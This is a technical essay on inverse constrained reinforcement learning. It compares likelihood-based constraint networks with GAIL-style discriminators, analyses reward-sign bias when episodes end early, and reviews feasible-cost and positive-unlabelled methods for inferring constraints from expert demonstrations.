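The likelihood does not determine the overall scale of ζ. In a task with a fixed horizon T, multiplying every output by k multiplies both ζ(τ) and Z(ζ) by k^T, so the probabilities stay the same. In the four-action example, the likelihood requires only that the forbidden action has an output of 0 and the three permitted actions have equal outputs, so 0, 1, 1 and 1 fit the expert's behaviour as well as 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3. The penalty favours the largest possible factor, which brings the outputs for the permitted actions to 1. If episodes can end early, the factor no longer cancels, because longer trajectories are multiplied by k more times.

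### The policy step uses a different penalty

The derivation assumes a learner that maximises r + (1/β) log ζ plus entropy. The learner that Anwar and colleagues train solves a constrained problem instead, with the cost 1 − ζ:

maximise J(π, r) + H(π)/β subject to J(π, 1 − ζ) ≤ α.

They solve it with a Lagrange multiplier, so in effect the learner trains on r − λ(1 − ζ). The two penalties agree if ζ is exactly 0 or 1 and λ goes to infinity, but otherwise they can differ widely. With β = 1 and λ = 5.2, the multiplier that met a budget of 0.01 in the four-action example, an output of 0.5 multiplies an action's weight by 0.5 in the likelihood but by 0.07 in the policy step. An output of 0 removes the action entirely in the likelihood, but the policy step only multiplies its weight by 0.006.

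Anwar and colleagues prove that the constrained problem still leads to the maximum-entropy distribution over permitted trajectories. But the proof sets λ to zero for trajectories within the budget and to infinity for those above it, while the algorithm uses one λ for all trajectories. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues state the condition more carefully: the cost 1 − ζ with a zero budget is equivalent to the hard constraint only when ζ is exactly 0 or 1. ζ usually comes from a sigmoid, which never reaches either value, so in practice the budget has to be slightly above zero.

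The choice of cost has several effects:

- The network's update is no longer exactly the gradient of the likelihood, because its second term uses samples from a different learner. The update still vanishes when the learner matches the expert, so the end point survives, but there is no guarantee that each update on the way there raises the likelihood.
- The overall level of ζ now matters. With outputs of 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, every action has a cost of at least 0.7, and no policy can meet a small budget.
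- The penalty for a single step can't exceed λ, so a large enough reward can still outweigh it until λ has grown.

The reported settings depart from the derivation in two more ways. First, the paper's text specifies a very small positive budget, but its list of settings gives a budget of 0 for every environment. The cost is then always above the budget, so λ can only rise. Second, the entropy bonus is also listed as 0, so nothing in the objective keeps the learner's behaviour as varied as that of a maximum-entropy expert. In the four-action example, a learner without entropy would eventually always take action 2, while the expert takes it only two-thirds of the time. The likelihood gradient would then lower ζ on the action the expert takes most often. With δ = 0.5, the penalty prevents this as long as ζ on action 2 is above 0.4. The mismatch matters less if the expert is close to a perfect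 optimiser.

The cost of a whole trajectory also has more than one definition. The constrained problem above adds up the costs of individual steps. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues instead use 1 − ∏ζ, which is close to 1 as soon as any step has an output near 0. This is stricter about a single bad step, but further bad steps add little to the cost.

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) removes the mismatch by training the policy, the multiplier λ and the cost network on a single Lagrangian. The learner maximises r − λc plus causal entropy, while the cost network is trained by gradient descent on λ(E_E[c] − E_π[c]), which lowers the cost of the expert's state-action pairs and raises that of the learner's. Up to a constant factor, this update uses the likelihood gradient for an expert that treats the constraint as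 a finite penalty λc. Because the method uses causal entropy, it also suits environments with random transitions.

### The two losses term by term

The constraint network and GAIL's discriminator are trained on the same data and can have the same architecture. The following comparison of their losses is simple algebra on the formulas, not taken from the papers. It holds the learner's samples fixed and omits the penalty on 1 − ζ.

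Training ζ as a discriminator means maximising E_E[log ζ] + E_π[log(1 − ζ)]. Since ∇log(1 − ζ) = −[ζ/(1 − ζ)] ∇log ζ, the two gradients are

cross-entropy: E_E[ ∇log ζ ] − E_π[ (ζ/(1 − ζ)) ∇log ζ ],

likelihood: E_E[ ∇log ζ ] − E_π[ ∇log ζ ].

The likelihood and cross-entropy treat the expert's pairs identically, but the likelihood weights the learner's pairs equally, while cross-entropy weights them by ζ/(1 − ζ). This weight is 9 for a pair with an output of 0.9 and 1/9 for a pair with an output of 0.1, so cross-entropy concentrates on the learner's pairs that the network still classifies as permitted. The importance weights of Anwar and colleagues have a similar effect within each round of updates, since they fall as the outputs for the learner's pairs fall.

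The effect is easier to see in the sigmoid's input, which is unbounded. The table shows how strongly one sample pushes it up or down. The last column is for Baert and colleagues' method with a single cost c = 1 − ζ.

| Sample | Cross-entropy | Likelihood | Single Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert | 1 − ζ | 1 − ζ | λζ(1 − ζ) |
| From the learner | −ζ | −(1 − ζ) | −λζ(1 − ζ) |

When the learner takes a state-action pair that the expert never takes, and the network's output for that pair is close to 1, cross-entropy corrects the output quickly, while the likelihood correction is weak. As the output approaches 0, the cross-entropy correction almost disappears, but the likelihood correction stays at full strength for as long as the learner takes the pair.

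The next table shows the same pattern in the four-action example, giving the average push on each action for the untrained learner. If every output starts at 0.5, the weight ζ/(1 − ζ) is 1 and the two losses give the same first update. With a starting output of 0.9 for every action, the two losses push the outputs for the permitted actions in different directions.

| Action | Both losses, ζ = 0.5 | Likelihood, ζ = 0.9 | Cross-entropy, ζ = 0.9 |
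|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (forbidden) | −0.32 | −0.06 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +0.21 | +0.04 | −0.15 |
| 3 | +0.08 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| 4 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

Cross-entropy lowers the outputs for the permitted actions from 0.9 toward 0.737, the optimal discriminator's value for this learner. The likelihood instead pushes each output all the way to 1 if the expert takes the action more often than the learner, and all the way to 0 if the learner takes it more often, as long as the learner's samples stay fixed.

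In this example, that gives the correct constraint after a single round. In a task with many steps, the learner may pass through safe places, such as the path to the lion's bridge, more often than the expert does, and a network trained for too long on the same samples would mark those places as forbidden too. The fixed-sample objective also has no maximum, because −E_π[log ζ] grows without limit as ζ approaches 0 on a pair that only the learner takes. The true likelihood is bounded because Z(ζ) changes with the network. Between policy updates, the importance weights and early stopping substitute for that dependence.

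The losses also differ on behaviour that the expert and the learner share. If both visit a state-action pair equally often, the two gradient terms of the likelihood loss cancel at any network output, whereas those of cross-entropy cancel only at 0.5. With finite samples, the cancellation is only approximate. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) describes a related update, which raises the cost of past learners' behaviour while keeping the expert's cost within a budget. Where the two sets of trajectories overlap, the update pushes the cost of the same states both up and down, which slows learning. The paper addresses this by giving less weight to learner trajectories that resemble the expert's.

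### Where the outputs end up

Once the learner matches the expert, the constraint network and the discriminator differ in the level of their outputs. The table gives the limits in the four-action example, assuming each action has a separate output.

| Training signal | Learner | Permitted actions | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | untrained, held fixed | 0.737 | 0 |
| Likelihood | untrained, held fixed | 1 | 0 |
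| Cross-entropy | matches the expert | 0.5 | no gradient |
| Likelihood | matches the expert | no gradient | no gradient |
| Likelihood with penalty | matches the expert | 1 | no gradient |

After the learner matches the expert, cross-entropy keeps changing the network's outputs for permitted actions until they no longer distinguish the expert from the learner. The likelihood gradient becomes zero for any ζ, so the network keeps the constraint it has learned. With the penalty on 1 − ζ, the outputs for permitted actions instead rise to 1. As with GAIL's discriminator, none of the three signals still affects the output for the forbidden action, so that output can drift. If it rises enough for the learner to try the action again, the learner's samples push it back down.

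The level matters because it sets the cost in the policy step. Anwar and colleagues test two baselines, one of which is a binary classifier trained with cross-entropy and then used as ζ in the constrained problem. When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the classifier's cost is 0.5 for every permitted pair, or 500 over an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting. No policy can bring that below a budget near zero, so λ keeps rising, and a large λ magnifies small errors in ζ until they may outweigh the reward. This may partly explain why the classifier did worse than the likelihood method in their experiments. In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues argue that such a classifier is weak because it is outside the maximum-entropy framework, and that this often makes the constraint harder to identify.

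GAIL-Constraint, the other baseline, avoids this problem because it has no budget or multiplier. When the policy matches the expert, GAIL-Constraint's log ζ term adds −0.69 to the reward of every permitted action, which leaves the best behaviour unchanged in a task of fixed length.

### A discriminator with the likelihood's gradient

Cross-entropy does not in itself rule out learning a constraint by maximum likelihood. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, consider a discriminator for whole trajectories of the form

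D(τ) = p(τ) / ( p(τ) + π(τ) ), with p(τ) = exp(−c(τ))/Z,

where π(τ) is the learner's known probability of following the trajectory and c is a learned cost. They treat Z as an extra parameter and show that the value of Z that minimises the cross-entropy loss is an estimate of the partition function. At this value, the gradient of the loss with respect to the cost network equals that of the maximum-entropy likelihood, estimated from a mixture of expert and learner samples. AIRL applies the same idea to single state-action pairs.

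Replacing exp(−c(τ)) with exp(β r(τ)) ζ(τ) fits a constraint network into this form. A cross-entropy loss on the resulting D would train ζ by maximum likelihood, because the formula already contains the reward and the learner's probabilities, and the network has to represent only the constraint. GAIL's network has to represent the whole ratio between expert and learner. When the learner matches the expert in the four-action example, D is 0.5 on each permitted action in both methods. But ζ is only one factor inside D, so it can still be 1 on the permitted actions and 0 on the forbidden one.

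## What it means that a constraint can only forbid

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes the outer step of constraint learning as training a classifier to separate the learner's states from the expert's as far as possible. That is also a fair description of GAIL's discriminator. Apart from the nominal reward, the difference must therefore come from limits on the classifier's output or on how the learner uses it. The phrase "can only forbid" covers three such limits:

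- The cost is never negative: c(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state-action pair.
- The cost is zero on what the expert does: c(s, a) = 0 wherever ρ_E(s, a) > 0.
- A positive cost removes the pair from the learner's options, however much reward the pair offers.

It is easy to run these together. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a positive cost so that the constraint can only discourage the learner from visiting states that the expert doesn't visit. But a positive cost can also fall on states that the expert does visit, so the sign alone does not achieve this. The methods described so far combine the limits in different ways:

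| Learned term | Never rewards | Zero on the expert's behaviour | Removes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D) | no | no | no |
| GAIL-Constraint's term, log ζ | yes | no, −0.69 after a match | only where ζ is exactly 0 |
| Cost 1 − ζ, with the penalty that pulls ζ towards 1 | yes | approximately | only as λ goes to infinity |
| Forbidden set C | yes | yes | yes |

The division into three limits, and the proofs and four-action calculations below, do not come from the papers but follow from the definitions by elementary algebra.

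### The sign in a task of fixed length

Suppose every episode lasts exactly T steps, without discounting. For any function f and any constant k,

J(π, f + k) = J(π, f) + kT for every policy π,

so J(π, f + k) − J(π_E, f + k) = J(π, f) − J(π_E, f).

With discounting over an infinite horizon, k/(1 − γ) replaces kT. Subtracting a cost c between 0 and 1 from 1/2 gives a reward between −1/2 and 1/2, and every reward in that range comes from exactly one such cost. The expert's return minus the learner's return then equals the learner's cost minus the expert's cost. Non-negative costs therefore distinguish policies exactly as well as rewards that can take either sign.

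A non-negative cost can make the learner more likely to take a particular action by penalizing all the others. In the four-action example, if actions 1, 2 and 3 have a cost of 1, action 4 has a cost of 0, and λ = 3, the untrained learner's probability of taking action 4 rises from 3% to 40%. A reward of 3 for action 4, with no costs, has exactly the same effect.

The difference in sign between GAIL's rewards and an ICRL network's penalties doesn't affect the learner's behaviour if the task has a fixed length and the outputs are bounded. A designer could make GAIL's reward negative everywhere by subtracting a constant, and the learner would behave the same way.

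The sign does matter when the budget is fixed, because adding k to the cost requires adding kT to the budget. Suppose the budget is zero and the expert obeys the constraint. Then Σ ρ_E(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ 0. If no term in this sum is negative, every term must be zero, so the cost is zero on everything the expert does. If costs could be negative, the sum could be zero because negative costs for some of the expert's actions cancelled positive costs for others. A non-negative cost, a zero budget and an expert that obeys the constraint therefore together imply the second limit in the list.

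### The sign when episodes can end early

If the length L of an episode depends on the policy, the constant no longer cancels:

J(π, f + k) = J(π, f) + k E[L].

A positive constant in the reward encourages the learner to prolong the episode, and a negative one encourages it to end the episode early. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for imitation and reward learning, includes two tasks that isolate this effect. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. The reward for every step is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. Although the rewards differ only by a constant, the best policy is to stay in the first task and leave in the second. An imitation algorithm biased towards ending episodes early will do well on the second task and badly on the first, regardless of what it has learned from the demonstrations.

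*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traces the bias to a convention in many implementations of assigning zero reward to everything after an episode ends. Ending an episode therefore forfeits reward when the reward is −log(1 − D), which is positive at every step, but avoids further penalties when it is log D, which is negative at every step.

They illustrate the first case with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The learner goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal. Half of the expert's samples are steps from 1 to 2 and half are steps to the goal. Of the learner's samples, half are steps from 1 to 2, a quarter are steps back and a quarter are steps to the goal. The optimal discriminator therefore outputs 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the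 goal and 0 for the step back. In natural logarithms, the rewards −log(1 − D) are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the direct route returns 1.78 and the route with the loop returns 2.44, so the reward favors looping over the expert's route.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) generalises the example. Suppose an ideal discriminator gives a reward of R for each expert action and nothing for any other action. A learner can follow the expert until the last step and then alternate forever between a non-expert action and an expert one. It loses the final reward of R but collects rewards with a discounted total of Rγ/(1 − γ²). This total is at least R when γ ≥ 1 − γ², which requires γ to be at least 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it is about 50 times R.

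The bias can help on some tasks and hurt on others. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that is rewarded for staying upright. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so that it carried no information about the expert. With the reward −log(1 − D), the robot still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score and better than behavioural cloning. The same reward function failed completely on tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block in as few steps as possible, even with 600 demonstrations. A good score on tasks like Hopper is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned much.

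Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, an episode can end early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, an episode can also end early in failure, either because the agent opens the wrong one of four doors, opens a blue door before a red one, or touches lava. The table gives the share of episodes in which the learner completed the task. The row for Discriminator-Actor-Critic uses Jena and colleagues' own version, which learns only from fresh data.

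| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | Four doors | Red, then blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| log D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| log D with D fixed at 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.65 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The always-positive reward failed in almost every task, and episodes under it ran to the time limit. With the constant penalty, the learner solved Empty without any demonstrations. Jena and colleagues conclude that the reward that can be positive or negative is best because it removes both biases. The evidence that it beats log D is weaker, since each figure comes from three training runs with 20 episodes each. Kostrikov and colleagues found that AIRL's reward, which has the same form as the one Jena and colleagues prefer, tends to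 be negative early in training, when the discriminator easily distinguishes the learner from the expert. In tasks that reward survival, the learner may then end episodes early to avoid further penalties.

Constraint learning can have the same problem. Suppose the nominal reward is 0.5 for every step that a robot stays upright, and falling ends the episode. If GAIL-Constraint's learner matches the expert, log ζ adds −0.69 to each permitted step, so staying upright gives −0.19 per step, or −19 over 100 steps. If the network outputs 0.001 for the fall, falling immediately gives a total of about −7. Falling therefore gives the higher return, so the learner moves away from the expert's behaviour after matching it. If the network instead outputs 1 for the permitted steps, their reward stays at 0.5 and the learner has no reason to fall.

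Discriminator-Actor-Critic corrects the bias by also learning a reward for the time after an episode ends. It adds an artificial state that the agent enters at the end and never leaves, and the discriminator learns from this state as from any other. Every trajectory then has infinite length, so adding a constant k to the reward again changes every policy's return by k/(1 − γ), and its sign no longer affects which policy is best. Jena and colleagues argue that this works less well when an episode can end in several ways, because good and bad endings lead to the same artificial state and collect the same reward there.

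Even if the cost is zero on the expert's behaviour, some of the bias remains elsewhere. A learner that enters costly states can still reduce its total cost by ending the episode, including by having an accident that the designer would want it to avoid.

### A cost that is zero on the expert's behaviour

If the cost function must be zero on every state-action pair the expert visits, the expert's total cost is zero, and the learner incurs cost only on pairs the expert never visits. The best such function with values between 0 and 1 assigns 1 to each of those pairs. The learner's average cost per step is then the share of its steps that are on pairs the expert never visits.

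Without this limit, the best cost between 0 and 1 is 1 for every pair that the learner visits more often than the expert. The average gap per step is then the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures, after scaling each to sum to 1. This distance measures departures in both directions, since the learner can visit some pairs more often only by visiting others less often. The share outside the expert's behaviour is a one-sided measure and can never exceed the total variation distance.

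The four-action example shows how far apart the two measures can be.

| Learner | Average reward | Total variation distance | Largest cost that is zero on the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.49 | 0.644 | 0.644 |
| Copy of the expert | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 2 | 2.00 | 0.335 | 0 |
| Action 2 in 90% of cases, action 1 in 10% | 2.10 | 0.335 | 0.10 |
| Always action 4 | 0 | 0.910 | 0 |

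For the untrained learner, the measures agree, because the forbidden action is the only one it takes more often than the expert does. They differ for a learner that always takes action 2. This learner obeys the constraint and earns 2, compared with the expert's 1.575, but its total variation distance from the expert is 0.335. The next learner in the table breaks the constraint one time in ten but has the same total variation distance, so only the one-sided measure distinguishes the two.

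Like total variation, the Jensen-Shannon divergence used by GAIL's discriminator measures differences in both directions. For the learner that always takes action 2, D* is 0.40 on that action and 1 on actions 3 and 4, so the reward −log(1 − D) is 0.51 for action 2 and unbounded for the other two. Training on this reward moves the learner towards actions 3 and 4, which earn less task reward, until it makes the expert's mistakes as often as the expert does. This is correct if the aim is to copy the expert, but if the demonstrations are meant to show only what is allowed, the learner loses 0.42 of task reward for no benefit.

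AIRL's reward, log D − log(1 − D), also fails to meet the limit, which requires zero cost on the expert's behaviour whatever the learner does. The reward is zero on permitted actions once the learner matches the expert, but it is −0.41 for action 2 against the learner that always takes that action.

Hugessen and colleagues give a practical case for this kind of freedom. Human operators may run power networks inefficiently, but they follow safety rules that nobody has fully written down. Imitation alone generally cannot outperform the expert, so a company that wants to improve on these operators needs a learner that follows their safety rules and does the rest of the job better.

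The learner in the last row of the table always takes action 4. It also has zero cost under the one-sided measure, although it earns nothing and behaves very differently from the expert. Only the nominal reward rules it out. If the designer supplied no reward, every policy within the expert's range of actions would count as equally good.

Once the cost is zero on the expert's pairs, adversarial training needs no separate rule to keep it from going negative on pairs that only the learner visits. The network is trained to maximize the learner's cost minus the expert's, and a negative cost on such a pair would reduce that difference.

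The closest published comparison between pushing the expert's cost to zero and constraining only the cost's sign is an ablation by Hugessen and colleagues on five simulated control tasks. One version of their method clips the cost to a fixed positive range, which enforces only the sign. Another adds the average of c² over the expert's data to the loss, which pulls the cost there towards zero. This version enforces the sign only loosely, because its leaky ReLU output allows slightly negative values. Replacing the clipping with the squared penalty raised the return earned before the first violation more than any other modification they tried. The gain was statistically significant on three of four summary measures. Violations rose slightly, but not significantly.

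This result would be expected if a cost on the expert's own path discourages the learner from doing the task. But either of two other factors could explain part of the gain. The clipped version also rescales the rewards using their running mean and variance, and clipping can stop a network from learning because the gradient vanishes outside the allowed range.

In practice, the method has only a sample of the expert's behaviour. In a continuous environment, the learner almost never repeats a demonstrated state-action pair exactly, so a cost that is zero only on the recorded pairs could penalise nearly everything the learner does. The size of the zero-cost region around each recorded pair depends on the network and its regularisation.

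A weaker version of this limit applies to soft constraints. Gaurav and colleagues use the example of a rule to consume no more than 3 units of energy on average. An expert that obeys the rule still consumes energy, so its behaviour has a positive cost, but the total must stay within the budget. The constraint sets only an upper bound, so a learner that uses 2 units satisfies it, whereas matching the expert's occupancy measure would require the learner to use as much energy as the expert does.

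### Removing behaviour instead of pricing it

In Scobee and Sastry's work, hard constraints delete actions from the environment. They give the example of a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². For a particular car on a particular road, a speed limit may rule out everything above 100 km/h, and a weak engine may rule out accelerations above 4 m/s². The constraint set contains both limits, although one is legal and the other physical. The nominal reward determines how fast to drive within them.

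In the maximum-entropy model, any two permitted trajectories keep the same relative probability, exp(β(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))), whatever else the set forbids. Removing trajectories is not necessary for this, because a penalty also preserves the ratio between two trajectories of equal cost. In the four-action example, a learner trained on r − λc takes action 2 exactly e ≈ 2.72 times as often as action 3 at every value of λ, because both have zero cost. The nominal reward still ranks the expert's actions for the same reason.

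Because a hard constraint removes forbidden state-action pairs entirely, the size of their cost doesn't matter. Anwar and colleagues point out in a footnote that when the budget is zero, any positive cost is enough to forbid a pair, and 1 − ζ assigns it a cost of 1. A hard constraint therefore classifies each pair only as allowed or forbidden, while a discriminator gives it a number.

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast such a cost with a *reward correction*, a learned term Δr added to the reward r in place of a separate constraint. For the correction to be valid, every action the expert takes must have the highest value in its state under r + Δr. Suppose the expert in the four-action example always takes action 2. Since action 1 has a nominal reward of 3 and action 2 has a reward of 2, the correction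 must raise action 2 relative to action 1 by at least 1. It can subtract 1 from action 1 or add 1 to action 2, so a correction may reward as well as forbid. The size it needs also depends on the nominal reward, so a correction that works with one reward may fail with another. With a zero budget, any positive cost on action 1 forbids it, whether the cost is 0.001 or 1,000.

Gaurav and colleagues note that when outcomes are random, an agent can rarely reduce the probability of violating a constraint to zero. If a gust of wind can push a drone into a forbidden area wherever it flies, a strict ban leaves the drone with no permitted policy.

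### A constraint that forbids everything except one path

Even within these limits, a constraint can control everything the learner does. In the lion example, suppose the constraint forbids every state-action pair except those on one particular walk across the upper bridge. The cost is still never negative and still zero on the expert's behaviour, but the learner has exactly one permitted action at every step, so the nominal reward has no influence on what it does. A reward of 1 for each step of that walk and 0 for everything else would produce the same behaviour. Gaurav and colleagues take the reward as given because it is often impossible to tell from behaviour alone whether a reward or a constraint produced it.

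Maximum likelihood also reaches this extreme if nothing limits the search, so Scobee and Sastry build their constraints from single states, actions and features. Their 9-by-9 grid has 81 states and 8 actions, which gives up to 648 state-action pairs and about 10^195 possible sets of pairs, but only 92 of these single constraints. They also mention the stricter option of choosing from a library of plausible constraints prepared in advance, for example by calculating the states from which a collision is unavoidable.

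A constraint gives less control over random behaviour than a reward does. Suppose an expert in the four-action example takes actions 2 and 3 equally often. If both actions are permitted, a maximum-entropy learner with β = 1 takes action 2 about 2.72 times as often as action 3. If one is forbidden, the learner never takes it. No forbidden set reproduces the expert's equal proportions, but an extra reward of 1 for action 3 would. With several demonstrations, a constraint that permits all the recorded pairs also lets the learner switch between demonstrated routes where they cross.

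Gaurav and colleagues prove a result that resembles the one-path constraint. Their theoretical procedure finds the policy with the highest reward within the current budget and adds it to a list. It then changes the cost function to raise the cost of the policy with the lowest cost on the list, while keeping the expert within the budget. If only one policy achieves the expert's return, the procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trajectories as the expert, just as perfect imitation would. Their explanation is that every policy except the expert's eventually becomes infeasible.

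The explanation is stronger than the proof requires. The expert always stays within the budget, so the best permitted policy earns at least as much as the expert. Every policy on the list therefore does too, and the procedure never has to raise the cost of a policy that earns less than the expert. The learner ends up with the expert's behaviour because the expert is assumed to be the best policy that obeys the constraint. The expert in the four-action example is imperfect. The best permitted policy there is to take action 2 every time, and no cost that is zero on the expert's behaviour can rule it out.

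The zero cost on the expert's behaviour is therefore the only one of the three limits that separates constraint learning from imitation. The sign alone has no effect in tasks of fixed length, and in other tasks it biases the learner's choice of when to stop. Removal makes a prohibition hold regardless of the size of the reward, but it can force the learner to copy the expert as easily as it can enforce a single rule. A zero cost on the expert's behaviour lets the learner depart from the expert's proportions without penalty, and the nominal reward then determines which proportions it chooses. How much freedom this gives the learner depends on how much behaviour remains permitted, and in the one-path example there is none, even though all three limits hold.

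## Which learner behaviour counts as evidence of a constraint

How much behaviour a learned constraint permits depends on how the method labels the learner's samples. GAIL labels each one "not from the expert", which is always true. A constraint network trained on the same labels treats the samples as forbidden, even when the learner did something safe that the expert happened not to do.

Suppose that in the lion example the learner wanders early in training through a meadow where the expert never goes. A network trained to separate expert from learner will mark both the meadow and the lion's bridge as forbidden. The known reward distinguishes the two cases. Walking through the meadow delays arrival, so the expert would have avoided it even if it was allowed. Crossing the lion's bridge would have made the expert arrive sooner, so its avoidance of the bridge needs another explanation, such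 as a constraint.

### A test based on the expert's reward

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a condition on each state-action pair. For a function f, let Q^f(s, a) be the expected discounted total of f if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert's policy. Let V^f(s) be the total if it follows the expert's policy from the start, and let A^f = Q^f − V^f be the advantage. A cost function is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal under it. The *feasible cost set* keeps only those feasible functions that give a positive cost advantage to as few pairs as possible. A cost c belongs to this set if and only if every pair satisfies the condition that applies to it:

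- If the expert takes the action, so that π_E(a|s) > 0, then A^c(s, a) = 0.
- If the expert never takes it and A^r(s, a) > 0, then A^c(s, a) > 0.
- If the expert never takes it and A^r(s, a) ≤ 0, then A^c(s, a) ≤ 0.

An action the expert didn't take needs an extra cost only if it would have earned more reward than the expert's own behaviour. Without that cost, the expert could have improved its policy by taking the action, which contradicts the assumption that the policy was optimal.

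Under a hard constraint, the expert's total cost is zero, so if costs are non-negative, any action that leads to a cost exceeds the expert's total. Under a soft constraint, the expert can pass up a more rewarding action only if it has already used its whole budget, so that any extra cost would exceed it. The soft case also requires a deterministic expert, because one that randomizes could balance high-cost actions against low-cost ones.

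The example here is a grid from Yue and colleagues' later work on reward corrections, two cells wide and five high. The agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the top left, with γ = 0.7. The middle cell of the left column is forbidden, so the expert goes around it through the right column. The table applies the three conditions to the cell just below the forbidden one.

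| Action | Result | Q^r | A^r | Extra cost required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (expert) | enters the right column | 2.40 | 0 | no |
| Up | enters the forbidden cell | 4.90 | +2.50 | yes |
| Left | hits the wall and stays | 1.68 | −0.72 | no |
| Down | returns to the start | 1.18 | −1.22 | no |

If the learner had tried all three untaken actions, an ideal discriminator would output 0 for each of them.

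The test misses a violation in the same grid. When the expert is to the right of the forbidden cell, it goes up. Stepping left into the forbidden cell would take it to the goal just as quickly, so this action has zero reward advantage and receives no cost. A learner trained under such a cost could enter the forbidden cell from the side without losing any reward. The true constraint forbids entering the cell from any direction, so it isn't in the feasible cost set.

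Penalizing routes that only tie with the expert's reward would cause a different error. One cell higher in the right column, the expert can go up and then left, or left and then up. Both routes are safe and equally fast, so the expert's choice between them is not evidence of a constraint. In the text before the lemma, Yue and colleagues claim that a policy with the expert's reward but a different path must violate the constraint. These two routes are a counterexample to that claim, which the lemma itself does not make.

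When a sample of ten demonstrations happens not to include action 4, maximum likelihood wrongly infers a constraint on it. The test also avoids this error. The expert's average reward in such a sample is about 1.73 and action 4 earns 0, so the action has a negative advantage and no constraint is needed to explain its absence.

The main practical difficulty is that the test requires the expert's policy in states the expert may never visit. In the lion example, turning towards the lower bridge is safe. An expert placed on that path would walk back, so the turn has a negative advantage, and only the step onto the bridge has a positive one. The test therefore locates the lion correctly, but recordings of walks across the upper bridge don't show that the expert would turn back. Yue and colleagues avoid this problem in their analysis by letting the algorithm query the expert's action in any state.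 Even then, their upper bound on the number of samples is larger than the bound for learning a reward correction by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which they attribute to estimating reward advantages.

### Treating learner samples as unlabelled

With recordings alone, a method can detect that a learner's whole trajectory earned more than the expert's, but not which step broke the constraint. Positive-unlabelled learning suits this kind of data because it trains a classifier from examples known to be positive and an unlabelled set that mixes positives and negatives. Here the expert's samples are positive, meaning safe, and the learner's samples are the unlabelled mixture.

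Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, still train an ordinary classifier on expert against learner, but change how they read its output. Let f be the share of safe samples that come from the expert. If this share is the same in every safe state, then

P(expert | s) = f · P(safe | s),

so a state is more likely safe than not when the classifier's output is above f/2, instead of above 1/2. The four-action example fits the assumption exactly. For the untrained learner, D* is 0.737 on all three permitted actions, which gives f = 0.737 and a threshold of 0.37. After the learner matches the expert, the output falls to 0.5 but the threshold falls to 0.25, so the permitted actions stay permitted.

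The assumption fails when the learner divides its time among safe behaviours differently from the expert. For a learner that always takes action 2, D* is 0.40 on that action and 1 on actions 3 and 4. Peng and Billard suggest estimating f by the classifier's highest output on the demonstrations, which would be 1 here. The resulting threshold of 0.5 would forbid the best permitted action. In their experiments, they instead set the threshold by hand to 0.2 or 0.3. Any positive threshold would still forbid a safe state that only the learner visits, because D* is 0 there.

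A reward filter removes many of these cases. It keeps a learner trajectory only if its return is at least 1 + α times that of the demonstration from the same starting point, which would exclude the walk through the meadow. Without the filter, one bad policy update can lead the network to forbid safe states, which makes the next policy even worse.

The method also stores the states that look most clearly forbidden and keeps training on them, so that the network's output for those states doesn't drift once the learner stops visiting them. Peng and Billard observed such drift when they ran the maximum-likelihood method of Anwar and colleagues on an obstacle task. By iteration 18, the network had identified most of the forbidden area. By iteration 26, the learner and expert nearly overlapped, and the network no longer identified part of that area. By iteration 30, the learner was entering the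 obstacle again.

They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both the true and learned constraints divided by the area covered by either. Over five runs per task, their method had a higher IoU and fewer violations than maximum likelihood on two tasks with irregular constraints. On a simulated ant with a single straight wall, the difference was small.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Peng and Billard (2024) present their second method, which drops the equal-share assumption. After a similar reward filter, it measures the distance from each learner state to the nearest demonstrated states and labels the learner state infeasible only if that distance exceeds a threshold. It then expands this infeasible set with the closest state from each trajectory and trains a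 classifier on the expanded set and the demonstrations, ignoring the remaining learner states.

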